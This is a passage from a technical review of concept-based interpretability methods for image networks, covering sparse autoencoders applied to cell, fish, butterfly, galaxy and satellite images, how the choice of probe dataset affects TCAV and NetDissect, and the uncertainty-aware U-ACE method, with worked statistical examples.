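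Much of what networks use to recognise sex remains unexplained. Poplin and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.97, but Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that nobody had yet replicated it. Korot and colleagues later reached 0.93 with about 175,000 photographs, but their model's accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6% on photographs from another source, according to *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*. The model may therefore rely partly on features of the original dataset that do not distinguish male and female eyes in general. Delavari and colleagues' network was much less accurate, so explanations of it may have missed the signs that better networks use.

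## Cells, fish and butterfly wings: concepts learned without labels

If a network recognises male eyes by a pattern that nobody listed as a concept, TCAV has no score for that pattern. The listed concepts might all score low, or one might score high because it tends to occur with the pattern. Adding more concepts to the list helps only if somebody thinks to include the pattern.

Clustering needs no list of concepts, but a single cluster can mix several concepts, as the tumour-adipose feature did. Dictionary learning tries to separate them, now usually with a sparse autoencoder. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that sparse autoencoders are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones.

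### How a sparse autoencoder works

The autoencoder in the heart study compressed each image into a short list of numbers. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) usually turns its input into many more numbers than the input contains, but only a few of them can be nonzero.

Let $a$ be the activations for one patch of an image. The encoder computes a weight for each of $M$ directions,

$$s=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W(a-b)+c\big),$$

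where training sets the numbers in $W$, $b$ and $c$, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activations by adding up the directions $d_i$ in proportion to their weights:

$$\hat a=b+\sum_{i=1}^{M}s_i d_i .$$

Training minimises

$$L=\lVert a-\hat a\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{M}s_i .$$

The first term penalises bad reconstructions, and the second penalises large weights, which pushes most of them to zero. Researchers call each direction, together with its weight, a feature. A feature is active in a patch if its weight there isn't zero.

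For example, suppose that a layer has two activations, $b$ is zero, and the dictionary contains the directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$. Weights of 3 on $(1,0)$ and 4 on $(0,1)$ perfectly reconstruct a patch with the activations $(3,4)$, and so does a weight of 5 on $(0.6,0.8)$ alone. The weights add up to 7 in the first case and 5 in the second, so the penalty is lower when the single direction is used.

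Two SAE variants are common. A TopK SAE keeps only the $k$ largest weights for each input and sets the rest to zero. In a Matryoshka SAE, each of several nested parts of the dictionary must reconstruct the activations on its own, so the directions in the smallest part are the most general.

Most of the networks in this section learned from images alone and don't predict classes, so researchers can't compute sensitivity scores for them, which require a class score. An SAE feature shows that the network represents something, but to learn whether that is related to a gene or a species, a researcher has to compare the feature's weights with labels afterwards.

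### Cells with a gene switched off

Biologists often switch off a gene in living cells and photograph what happens. Researchers can already tell whether two genes have similar effects by comparing a network's activations for the two sets of images, but the result is a single number that doesn't show what the cells have in common. In *Towards scientific discovery with dictionary learning*, Donhauser, Ulicna and colleagues (2025) tried to break such activations down into features that a biologist could recognise. They used networks that had learned to fill in hidden parts of microscope images, whose six colour channels show different parts of the cell.

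They used a dictionary of 8,192 directions, but replaced the encoder with a search. Their algorithm, Iterative Codebook Feature Learning (ICFL), works as follows:

1. Take the activations for one piece of an image and find the five directions that line up with them best.
2. Calculate the weights with which these five directions reconstruct the activations most closely.
3. Subtract this reconstruction, and repeat the search on whatever remains. After 20 rounds, at most 100 directions have a weight.
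4. Adjust the directions slightly to reduce the remaining error, and move on to the next images.
5. After every 100 adjustments, look for pairs of directions that have become nearly identical, and replace one of each pair with a random direction.

The early rounds remove the most obvious patterns, so the later ones can pick up directions that have little to do with them.

Before the search, Donhauser and colleagues "whitened" the activations using control cells in which no gene had been switched off. Let $\mu$ be the average activations of the control cells, $u_i$ one of the main directions in which these cells vary, and $\sigma_i$ their standard deviation along it. Whitening replaces the activations $a$ with the numbers

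$$\tilde a_i=\frac{u_i\cdot(a-\mu)}{\sigma_i}.$$

Suppose control cells have a standard deviation of 10 along a direction that reflects the stages of cell division, and of 0.5 along a direction that reflects the shape of a small structure. Switching off a gene shifts the cells by 5 along the division direction and by 2 along the shape direction. Whitening divides each shift by the standard deviation, which gives 0.5 and 4. The change in shape will now count for much more in the dictionary's reconstruction error.

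Whitening uses prior knowledge, because someone had to know which cells were untreated and decide that the differences among them were uninteresting. Donhauser and colleagues call it a form of weak supervision. The decision can be wrong. If a gene acts mainly by changing how cells divide, whitening shrinks the effect that a biologist would want to see. The researchers also used labels to choose the layer, taking the one from which a linear classifier could best recognise groups of related genes.

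A dictionary is of little use if most of its directions never become active. Donhauser and colleagues counted the features that were active in fewer than one in 100,000 cases near the end of training:

| Unused features, of 8,192 | Without whitening | With whitening |
|---|---|---|
| ICFL | 55 | 341 |
| TopK SAE | 7,640 | 8,026 |

With whitening, the TopK SAE had only 166 active features. This is a large advantage for ICFL, although an active feature can still mean nothing to a biologist.

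The researchers therefore checked the features against five sets of labels. The accuracy in the table is that of a linear classifier that used the network's original activations and weighted every class equally. The last column counts the features that were active at least 20 percentage points more often in images of some class than in other images.

| Task | Classes | Accuracy by guessing | Accuracy from activations | Features favouring a class |
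|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell type | 23 | 4.3% | 97.2% | 455 |
| Experimental batch | 272 | 0.4% | 87.8% | 77 |
| Gene silenced with siRNA | 1,138 | 0.1% | 51.6% | 141 |
| Gene disabled with CRISPR | 5 | 20% | 94.6% | 2 |
| Group of related genes | 39 | 2.6% | 32.1% | 37 |

When Donhauser and colleagues replaced the activations with the dictionary's reconstructions, the classifiers kept nearly all their accuracy for cell types, batches and the five CRISPR genes, which have strong effects. They lost more accuracy on the 1,138 silenced genes and the 39 gene groups, where the differences are subtle and a biologist would most need help. The researchers say they don't know whether the dictionary, the size of the network or the way the network stores subtle changes is responsible.

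The network could identify the correct batch out of 272 nearly nine times in ten, even though a batch is only a set of cells that a laboratory handled together. So if the laboratory had treated two genes in different batches, a search for features that distinguish the genes could return a feature of the batch instead. Donhauser and colleagues guarded against this in the other tasks by training and testing their classifiers on different experiments.

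They also compared ICFL with 964 measurements that experts had designed for CellProfiler, a widely used program for analysing cell images. The best ICFL feature for each silenced gene was almost as specific to that gene as the best CellProfiler measurement. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.71, which the researchers take as a sign that ICFL captured similar patterns. But silencing some genes changes cells drastically and silencing others hardly changes them at all, so the scores of two unrelated sets of measurements would probably also correlate.

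Experts could describe many of the features, such as long, spindly cells, tightly packed cells and cells with an enlarged endoplasmic reticulum (a network of membranes inside the cell). Donhauser and colleagues looked most closely at a feature associated with switching off genes for adherens junctions, the structures that hold neighbouring cells together. The images with the strongest response showed small, round, isolated cells, as expected, but also some normal-looking ones, because CRISPR doesn't work in every cell. In five images, an expert classified 93 cells as affected and 31 as normal. The areas with a weak response covered 27 of the 31 normal cells and none of the affected ones.

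This is a good result for a method trained without labels for individual cells, but it is a rediscovery, because biologists already knew what these genes do. The feature may also be simpler than it looks, because it matched the empty background about as well as it matched affected cells. Features for several other genes responded most strongly where there were no cells. Donhauser and colleagues point out that exposed background is characteristic of cells that have lost their junctions. A comparison with a simple count of the cells in each image would show how much these features measure beyond crowding.

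### Household objects and parts of fish

In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) began with images whose contents were already known. They took DINOv3, a network trained on ordinary images without labels, and trained SAEs with 16,384 features on its activations for ImageNet photographs. They then used ADE20K, a separate dataset in which people have outlined objects such as beds and chandeliers. For each of 151 classes, they looked for the one feature that best predicted which patches contained the object.

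They compared the SAEs with three older methods, $k$-means clustering, principal component analysis (PCA) and SemiNMF. PCA finds the directions along which the activations vary most. SemiNMF represents the activations as a sum of directions with no negative weights, but doesn't push the weights to zero. They scored each feature by its average precision, which is 1 if the feature ranks every patch with the object above every patch without it. They counted a class as recovered if at least one feature reached 0.3.

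| Method | Active features per patch | Mean average precision | Classes recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k$-means | 1 | 0.031 | 3% |
| PCA | 256 | 0.093 | 8% |
| SemiNMF | 256 | 0.088 | 8% |
| Basic SAE | 379 | 0.224 | 26% |
| Matryoshka TopK SAE | 64 | 0.389 | 58% |

The SAEs have a clear advantage, though part of it may come from having more candidates. The best SAE feature for each class was chosen from 16,384, compared with 256 for PCA. The number of candidates doesn't fully explain the result, because $k$-means had 16,384 clusters and still did worst, with a best cluster for "person" that mostly picked out roads.

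The choice of network mattered about as much as the choice of method. When Beattie and colleagues trained the same kind of SAE on the Perception Encoder, a network trained on images paired with text, the SAE recovered only 9% of the classes. So an SAE may miss a concept that is clearly visible in the images.

For a more scientific test, the researchers trained SAEs on 56,300 photographs of fish and tested them on 4,600 others annotated with outlines of ten body parts. The best features reached a mean average precision of 0.54 and recovered seven of the ten parts, including heads and dorsal fins. They matched common parts much better than rare ones.

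This is expected because the training objective adds up the reconstruction errors over all patches, so a direction that improves one patch in 10,000 barely reduces the total. The measure also favours common parts, because a feature that ranks the patches at random has an average precision about equal to the share of patches that contain the part. Beattie and colleagues suggest that rare structures may need more data, targeted sampling or new algorithms. The difficulty with rare structures limits the method's use for discovery, since a sign that experts have overlooked is likely to be small or uncommon.

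### Telling butterfly mimics apart

An SAE with 16,384 features has far too many for a scientist to look through. Beattie and colleagues therefore ranked the features by how well each one distinguished two butterfly species, *Heliconius erato* and *Heliconius melpomene*. In many regions, the local subspecies of the two have evolved nearly identical wings. Biologists have spent decades working out the small differences between them, so an expert can check the results.

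For each image, the researchers took a feature's largest weight anywhere in the picture. They then compared the two subspecies with the Mann-Whitney $U$ statistic. Suppose there are $n_1$ images of one subspecies and $n_2$ of the other, which gives $n_1n_2$ ways to pair an image of *erato* with an image of *melpomene*. Put all the images in order from the smallest weight to the largest, and let $T$ be the sum of the positions of the *melpomene* images. Each of these positions counts the *melpomene* images up to and including that one, plus the *erato* images below it. Adding them up, and assuming no ties, gives

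$$T=\frac{n_2(n_2+1)}{2}+\text{pairs in which } \textit{melpomene} \text{ has the larger weight}.$$

The statistic is defined as

$$U=n_1n_2+\frac{n_2(n_2+1)}{2}-T,$$

so $U$ is simply the number of pairs in which *erato* has the larger weight. Dividing by $n_1n_2$ gives the share of such pairs, which is the AUC. A useless feature has a share of about 0.5, while a share near 0 is as informative as a share near 1. Beattie and colleagues therefore define

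$$\text{selectivity}=2\left|\frac{U}{n_1n_2}-0.5\right|.$$

With 20 images of each subspecies, there are 400 pairs. If the *erato* image has the larger weight in 380 of them, then $U/n_1n_2=0.95$ and the selectivity is $2\times0.45=0.9$. The selectivity would also be 0.9 if the *erato* image had the larger weight in only 20 pairs.

The researchers trained SAEs on 24,800 *Heliconius* images and ranked the features for three pairs of mimics. A co-author who specialises in these wing patterns then judged the five highest-ranked features for each pair. The top feature for each pair matched a known diagnostic trait: the hindwing fringe, the shape of the hindwing rays, and the position of the red patch on the forewing. Between 60% and 100% of the top five matched known traits, depending on the pair. The feature for ray shape also responded strongly to a butterfly labelled *melpomene* that turned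 out to be an *erato*.

These are better rediscoveries than most of those made with CAVs, because nobody gave the SAE a list of traits or of wing parts to examine. The only labels were the names of the subspecies. However, the judge was part of the team and saw only high-ranking features. The test would have been more convincing if an outside expert had judged a mix of these and low-selectivity features without knowing the ranks.

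This test also counts any feature that doesn't match a known trait as a failure, even though any new trait would be among them. Beattie and colleagues don't claim to have found a new trait. They describe their work as a prerequisite for discovery and leave the search for unknown traits to future research.

### High scores by chance

A search through 16,384 features will turn up some that separate two small groups by luck. Suppose that none of the features has anything to do with the subspecies, and that there are no ties. The expected number of high scores then depends strongly on the number of images:

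| Images of each subspecies | Selectivity | Features expected to reach it by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 130 |
| 10 | 0.9 or more | 3 |
| 20 | 0.9 or more | 0.0006 |

With five images of each, a perfect score is therefore not evidence on its own. With 20 of each, luck does not plausibly explain a score of 0.9. Sparse features often have a weight of zero in many images, and the resulting ties make extreme scores rarer than in the table. Beattie and colleagues also compared two layers and several levels of sparsity, which widened their search further.

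To check whether a feature scored well by luck, a researcher could rank the features on half of the butterfly images and recalculate the selectivity of the top five on the other half. With ten images per group, a feature that had scored 0.9 by luck would typically drop to about 0.2, while a feature that responded to a real difference would still score high. Beattie and colleagues don't describe such a check for the butterflies, though they did use separate photographs for evaluation on ADE20K. Most of their top features are unlikely to be due to luck because they match known traits, but a scientist looking for an unknown trait couldn't rely on such a match.

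*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) proposes a more formal safeguard called model-X knockoffs. The method creates a fake copy of each feature that relates to the other features in the same way but has no connection of its own to the label. If a selection rule picks many fakes, it is probably picking many uninformative real features too.

Neither safeguard would detect a confounder. If one collector had photographed most of the *erato* specimens and another most of the *melpomene*, a feature that responds to lighting could be highly selective in both halves of the data. Testing on butterflies from another collection would be better, and the best test would be to measure the trait itself, such as the width of the fringe, on specimens not used in the search.

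### Different features from the same data

Repeating the training may produce a different dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random initialization. They matched each feature in one SAE with a partner in the other. A feature counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means identical directions).

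The two SAEs shared only 42% of about 32,000 features for a small language model, Pythia 160M, and 30% of about 131,000 for a larger one, Llama 3 8B. Across nine runs on the small model, around 35% of the features in a typical SAE appeared in no other run. Many of these had a clear meaning, so each run probably misses some concepts that another finds.

SAEs with a penalty on the weights were more stable than TopK SAEs. Longer training also improved stability, while larger dictionaries reduced the overlap in features. Earlier studies of smaller SAEs had found that over 90% of the features recurred.

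These results come from language models, and the overlap could be higher or lower for images. They are still a concern for the butterfly findings, because Beattie and colleagues used large TopK dictionaries. But they also report that similar features ranked very highly in their other SAEs for all three pairs of mimics. Traits that separate the subspecies this clearly may well turn up in most runs, though a faint or rare trait might not.

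The size of the dictionary also changes what it contains. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared eight SAEs of 768 to 98,304 features for the language model GPT-2. When they added features from a larger SAE to a smaller one, some improved the reconstruction because they captured information the smaller SAE had missed. Others made it worse because they duplicated information it already had.

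They also trained a second SAE on the directions of the first and found that it could split many of them. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people and Germany, among others. Such combinations arise because of the sparsity penalty. If $(1,0)$ stands for "blue" and $(0,1)$ for "square" in the earlier example, then $(0.6,0.8)$ stands for "blue square", and using it alone incurs a smaller penalty than using the other two together. In a butterfly SAE, a red patch and its position on the wing might similarly form one feature or two.

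A finding can be true even if the dictionary that led to it is unstable. If only one run out of nine picks up a difference in the fringe, and a biologist confirms it by measurement, it doesn't matter that the other eight runs missed it. But the lack of a matching feature doesn't show that a trait is absent, and the number of features doesn't show how many traits distinguish two species.

The simplest remedy is to train several SAEs and start with the features that recur. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) proposes a more stable dictionary for vision models. It draws on archetypal analysis, an older technique in which every direction must be a weighted average of real data points. In one example, it produced separate features for a rabbit's ears, face, body and paws, while a plain TopK SAE divided the rabbit in less detail. Leask and colleagues doubt that a single correct dictionary exists, and recommend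 trying several sizes and keeping the one that suits the task.

### Galaxies and satellite images

Astronomers have far more images than they can look at, so galaxies are an obvious subject for SAEs. In *Re-envisioning Euclid Galaxy Morphology*, Wu and Walmsley (2025) applied SAEs to images from the Euclid space telescope, using two networks. One had learned from Galaxy Zoo, a project in which volunteers answer fixed questions about a galaxy's shape, and the other had learned to fill in hidden parts of the images.

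For each feature, they found the Galaxy Zoo answer it correlated with most strongly. This correlation averaged 0.30 across the 64 most active SAE features of the volunteer-trained network, compared with 0.18 across the first 64 PCA components. For only the first five of each, PCA averaged 0.62 and the SAE 0.40. So PCA captured the few most important known categories better, but the SAE continued to find recognisable ones beyond its first five features.

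The network that filled in hidden parts gave higher correlations, with an average of 0.52 for the 64 SAE features. But many of its features responded to faults in the images, such as overexposed stars and ghostly reflections, which the Galaxy Zoo labels also cover. A high correlation with human labels can therefore come from image faults instead of properties of the galaxies.

Wu and Walmsley mention SAE features that matched nothing in the questionnaire, including dust lanes in galaxies seen from the side and elliptical galaxies with bluer companions. Astronomers already knew about dust lanes, so that feature is a rediscovery. The companions could be a candidate finding if someone showed that they occur more often than chance alignments would produce. *Insights on Galaxy Evolution from Interpretable Sparse Feature Networks* (2025) instead builds the sparsity into the network itself, since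 an SAE added afterwards may not capture everything the network has learned.

The most demanding test so far comes from satellite images. In *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026) studied two networks that describe each 10-metre square of land by a list of numbers. They trained SAEs with 1,024 features, of which an average of 16 were active per square, and compared these features with maps of 20 kinds of land cover, such as water and cropland. For the network AlphaEarth, 88% of the SAE features matched at most one kind of land cover, while a typical number from the original list matched 12.

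This may be weaker evidence than it looks that the SAE had separated the network's concepts. Benson and colleagues also trained an SAE whose dictionary consisted of fixed random directions, so that only the encoder could learn, and 89% of its features matched at most one kind of land cover.

Sparsity explains this. A feature counted as a match for a kind of land cover if its AUC was at least 0.65. If a feature is active in a share $p$ of the squares with water and in no others, and always has the same weight when active, its AUC is $0.5+p/2$, so it must be active in at least 30% of those squares to count. The average feature was active in only 1.6% of all squares, so very few could match several kinds, and 80% of the trained SAE's features matched none of the 20.

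Training did help elsewhere. With AlphaEarth, the trained SAEs left 2.7% of the variation in the numbers unexplained, compared with 22% for the random dictionary, and did slightly better on two other measures of how well features match concepts. Benson and colleagues report that random dictionaries also nearly match trained ones on common tests for language models.

Benson and colleagues also looked for subtypes of vegetation that the land-cover maps don't distinguish. They picked three SAE features that were active mainly on trees and shrubs. For one of them, 80% of the 2,000 most active places had a tropical rainforest climate. For another, 91% had a subarctic or continental climate. This is only weak evidence that the SAE had divided woodland into meaningful types without labels. When the researchers divided the forest at random into compact regions of the same size, those regions agreed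 with the climate and vegetation maps about as well. Neighbouring places tend to have similar climates, so almost any compact region will look meaningful on such a map. The researchers conclude that only data collected on the ground could show whether the features separate types of vegetation or just parts of the world.

Neither Donhauser and colleagues nor Beattie and colleagues compared their results with a random dictionary. For the butterflies, someone could easily do this by ranking the features of a random dictionary by selectivity, mixing the top five with those of the trained SAE, and asking an expert to judge them without knowing which dictionary each came from. If both sets matched known traits equally often, DINOv3 and the ranking would explain most of the result, and researchers could skip training the dictionary.

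## One scene classifier, several explanations: the effect of the images and concepts chosen

A person chooses TCAV's concepts, so they don't change with each training run as a sparse autoencoder's do. But the person must also choose images that show those concepts, and this choice can greatly change the explanation. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*. They used a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network, trained to sort the photographs of the Places365 dataset into 365 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and cornfields.

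Places365 labels the scene in each photograph but not the objects, so researchers usually explain a network trained on it with a separate probe dataset in which people have labelled the objects. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the explanations from two probe datasets, one with 19,733 images from ADE20K and the other with 10,103 from PASCAL.

### Hockey without ice

Their simplest method was a logistic regression that predicts the network's output from the labelled objects in a photograph. A penalty limits how many objects the regression uses, and the objects with the largest weights form the explanation. The table shows four of the ten scenes they picked at random.

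| Scene | Explanation from ADE20K | Explanation from PASCAL |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Cornfield | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tyre, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |
| Legislative chamber | seat, chair, pedestal, flag, witness stand | microphone, book, paper |

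Both columns describe the same network, but the photographs differ. Dogs appear in 12% of the PASCAL images and 0.5% of the ADE20K images, which is probably part of the reason "dog" appears in the explanation for cornfields. PASCAL's bedroom images often show a person or an animal asleep on a bed, with little of the room visible.

NetDissect, an older method that names single neurons, also gave different results with different datasets. It compares the part of each image where a neuron is most active with the parts that people labelled as, say, "horse", and divides the overlap by the combined area. A neuron gets the name of the concept with the highest score, if that score is above 0.04. Of the 123 neurons that passed this threshold with both ADE20K and PASCAL, 60 received very different names. (A supplement to *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2023) gives the number as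 69.) One neuron was labelled a pool-table detector with ADE20K and a horse detector with PASCAL.

Such neurons may respond to two things. The supplement argues against this because only 7 of the 69 passed the threshold for both names within one dataset. This check is weak because many of the scores for ADE20K's names in PASCAL are exactly zero, as they would be if PASCAL had no pool tables. A neuron that responded to both pool tables and horses would then seem to respond only to horses.

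For TCAV, Ramaswamy and colleagues trained two CAVs for each of 32 fairly common concepts, one on ADE20K and one on PASCAL. The CAVs recognised their concepts well, with average AUCs of 0.92 on ADE20K and 0.88 on PASCAL. Yet the average cosine similarity between the two CAVs for a concept was only about 0.08. It was −0.02 for "rock" and only 0.27 even for "ceiling". Two random directions in this layer's 512-dimensional activation space would typically have a similarity within 0.04 of zero.

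Different CAVs can produce the same TCAV score. If two activations always rise and fall together, a CAV that uses only the first will recognise the concept as well as a CAV that uses only the second, and if the class score increases with both activations, the two TCAV scores will match. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the CAVs but not their TCAV scores. However, they used the last layer before the output, where the class score is a weighted sum of the activations. Its gradient is therefore the same for every image, so a TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. If the class score increases along one CAV and decreases along the other, the concept will appear to matter for every image with the first CAV and for none with the second.

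A CAV also depends on its negative images. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, call the choice of these images rather arbitrary and show that it can strongly influence the vector. Even when the source of negative images is fixed, the vector varies with the random sample drawn from it. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, found that this variation shrinks as the sample grows.

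The supplement also describes a way to judge a probe dataset before using it. The researchers erased the network's final layer and trained a new one to reproduce the original predictions, using only the probe images. The new layer agreed with the old one on 75.7% of images with ADE20K and 63.7% with PASCAL. The original layer would have scored 100%, so the shortfall comes from the probe images, which don't contain enough of the right scenes to determine the network's behaviour. In a similar test on a bird classifier, using images like those it had been trained on, the agreement was 89.3%.

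Ramaswamy and colleagues sensibly recommend probe images that resemble the training images. But two explanations can differ without either being wrong, because a network's dependence on dogs across a set of photographs can vary with the number of dogs in them. A scientist who wants to know about a particular group of patients should therefore use images from those patients. The lymph node study instead took its concept images from breast tissue, which may have contributed to its odd result for nuclear area.

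### Concepts that are harder to learn than the scene

Explaining "bathroom" by "toilet" assumes that the network can recognise toilets. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how easily a linear classifier could learn concepts, scenes and bird species from the activations of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. They used average precision, adjusted to make rare and common concepts comparable. The median was 7.6% for the concepts in Broden, a collection that includes ADE20K and PASCAL, and 37.5% for the Places365 scenes. For a dataset of birds, the median was 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species.

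One method writes each prediction as a sum of concept directions. For all ten scenes checked, at least one of its top five concepts was harder to learn than the scene itself. For bathrooms (43.3%), all five were harder: toilet (39.9%), shower (18.8%), countertop (12.6%), bathtub (11.1%) and screen door (9.6%). A network that can barely detect screen doors is unlikely to use them to identify bathrooms. More likely, the direction called "screen door" partly represents bathrooms.

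The comparison somewhat favors the scenes, because the scene classifier learned them from a large dataset made for that purpose, whereas each concept had only a linear classifier and the examples in the probe dataset. Some concepts might be easy to learn from more examples. A network can also make some use of a feature that it detects unreliably. Still, a low score is a good reason to doubt the label on a CAV, and checking the score takes little work.

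### How many concepts people can use

Ramaswamy and colleagues also asked 125 people recruited online to tick the concepts they saw in a photograph. The explanation then used the ticked concepts to score four possible scenes. The researchers chose photographs for which ticking the concepts perfectly would give the network's prediction the highest score. A comparison group instead saw ten example images for each scene and guessed the network's prediction.

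| Explanation | Median time per photograph | Concepts recognised | Predictions matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% |

People missed many concepts, and the concept explanations were hardly more useful than examples. Most participants (82%) preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6% preferred 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use no more than 32. That limit rests mainly on these preferences, since the share of matched predictions was about the same for 8 concepts as for 32. The participants also had little experience of machine learning and were looking at everyday scenes. A pathologist might manage a longer list of familiar terms, but would still have to rate every term on every slide to validate it.

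### An error band for every concept

Piratla and colleagues argue that explanations change with the images and the concept list because the usual methods ignore noise. Their method, Uncertainty-Aware Concept Explanations (U-ACE), estimates how well the network represents each concept and gives less weight to poorly represented ones.

U-ACE doesn't need labelled concepts. It uses CLIP, a model that has learned from captioned images to turn pictures and phrases into vectors, so that a picture and a fitting phrase point in similar directions. For a probe image $x$ and concept $k$, U-ACE works as follows:

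1. Let CLIP compute the cosine similarity between the image and the concept's name, $\cos\theta_k(x)$.
2. Find the direction in the network's own activations that best reproduces CLIP's scores for this concept over all the probe images. Let $\cos\alpha_k$ be the cosine similarity between the reproduced scores and CLIP's. It is 1 if the network's activations contain everything that CLIP's scores reflect.
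3. Give the concept an activation $m_k$ and an error $s_k$ in each image:

$$m_k(x)=\cos\theta_k(x)\cos\alpha_k,\qquad s_k(x)=\sin\theta_k(x)\sin\alpha_k .$$

4. Fit a linear model that predicts the class score from the activations $m_k$, with a penalty on concepts that have large errors.

The formulas in step 3 come from geometry. The image is at angle $\theta$ from CLIP's version of the concept, and the network's version is at angle $\alpha$ from CLIP's, so the angle between the image and the network's version can be anything from $\theta-\alpha$ to $\theta+\alpha$. Since $\cos(\theta\pm\alpha)=\cos\theta\cos\alpha\mp\sin\theta\sin\alpha$, the cosine of this angle is between $m-s$ and $m+s$.

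Suppose $\theta$ is 60°. With a good match ($\alpha=20°$), the activation is 0.47 and the error is 0.30, so the band runs from 0.17 to 0.77. With a poor match ($\alpha=80°$), the activation falls to 0.09 and the band runs from −0.77 to 0.94, so the value for the network's version of the concept could be almost anything.

For step 4, let $\epsilon_k$ be the average of $s_k(x)$ over the probe images. Before seeing the class scores, U-ACE assumes that the weight $w_k$ is probably close to zero, and closer for noisier concepts. In symbols, $w_k$ has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\lambda/\epsilon_k^2$, where $\lambda$ sets the overall strength of the assumption. Let $M$ be the table of activations, with a row for each image and a column for each concept, let $y$ be the class scores, and let $\sigma^2$ be the variance that the linear model leaves unexplained. Standard Bayesian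 regression then gives the weights a mean $\bar w$ and a covariance matrix $V$:

$$V=\Big(\frac{1}{\sigma^2}M^{\top}M+\frac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathrm{diag}(\epsilon_1^2,\dots,\epsilon_K^2)\Big)^{-1},\qquad \bar w=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,V M^{\top}y .$$

The means are the explanation, and the diagonal of $V$ gives the variance of each weight. With a single concept, the mean is simply

$$\bar w=\frac{\sum_i m_i y_i}{\sum_i m_i^2+\sigma^2\epsilon^2/\lambda}.$$

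If the sums are 50 and 100 and $\sigma^2/\lambda$ is 1,000, a concept with an error of 0.1 gets a weight of $50/110\approx0.45$, and one with an error of 0.9 gets $50/910\approx0.05$.

### When the right concept is missing from the list

The penalty matters most when the list lacks the concept that the network uses. Piratla and colleagues illustrate this with two concepts that barely overlap with it. Let $u$ be the property that determines the class score, so that $y=u$, and let $v$ be something unrelated. The listed concepts are

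$$c_1=0.01\,u+0.99\,v,\qquad c_2=0.02\,u+0.98\,v .$$

A sensible method would report that neither concept matters much. Least squares instead looks for weights $a_1$ and $a_2$ that reproduce the score exactly. The contributions of $u$ must add up to 1, and those of $v$ must cancel:

$$0.01\,a_1+0.02\,a_2=1,\qquad 0.99\,a_1+0.98\,a_2=0 .$$

The solution is $a_1=-98$ and $a_2=99$. The fit is perfect, and both concepts appear very important, with opposite signs. A slight change in the overlaps would change the weights completely. If $c_1$ had an overlap of 0.03 instead of 0.01, its weight would be $+98$.

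U-ACE gives both concepts values near zero, and a simple penalty on the weights illustrates why. Suppose that $u$ and $v$ are uncorrelated with variance 1, and that the method minimizes the mean squared error plus 0.1 times the sum of the squared weights. This total is about 1,940 for the perfect fit but only 1, the variance of $u$, if the method ignores both concepts. It is smallest with weights of −0.04 and 0.06.

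Ordinary ridge regression, which penalises all weights equally, would also solve this example. U-ACE adds a separate penalty for each concept, based on how well the network represents it. This should help most when a list mixes well-represented and poorly represented concepts.

### Why a longer list produces more false top concepts

A scientist might try to avoid missing concepts by listing everything imaginable. But as with the butterfly features, a longer list leaves more room for luck. Suppose that one relevant concept has an estimated weight of 3, and that the weights of the irrelevant ones scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 1, independently of each other. The chance that at least one of them beats the relevant concept is

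| Irrelevant concepts | Chance of a false top concept |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% |

In least squares, the scatter of the weights also grows with the number of concepts. With $n$ images and $K$ independent, normally distributed concepts, the variance of each weight is proportional to $1/(n-K-1)$. With 1,000 images, going from 100 concepts to 900 triples the standard deviation. Once there are more concepts than images, infinitely many sets of weights fit the data perfectly.

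U-ACE reduces the problem if the network's activations can't reproduce how CLIP's scores for irrelevant concepts vary, because such concepts then have a large $\alpha$ and a heavy penalty. However, a small $\alpha$ shows only that the network represents a concept, not that the class score depends on it. Many irrelevant concepts will also have a small $\alpha$ if there are few images. With 300 scans and 512 activations, some direction will reproduce almost any list of 300 scores exactly, so anyone using this approach on a small dataset should measure $\alpha$ on images not used to find the direction.

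### Stability, and what it leaves open

Piratla and colleagues report that U-ACE's explanations are stable when the concept list or the probe images change, and support this with a theoretical analysis and experiments. This is plausible because the penalty shrinks weights that would otherwise vary widely from one set of images to another.

However, a method that gave every concept the same score would be perfectly stable but uninformative. Piratla and colleagues also report that the explanations are faithful to the network, but this is harder to verify because nobody knows how much an ordinary network truly depends on each concept. Any reference for comparison is therefore also an estimate. Researchers haven't agreed on how to measure faithfulness either. Kumar (2026) points out in *Measuring the UnFaithfulness of Concept Based Explanations* that each new method for explanations without concept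 labels has come with its own new measure of faithfulness and no comparison of the measures.

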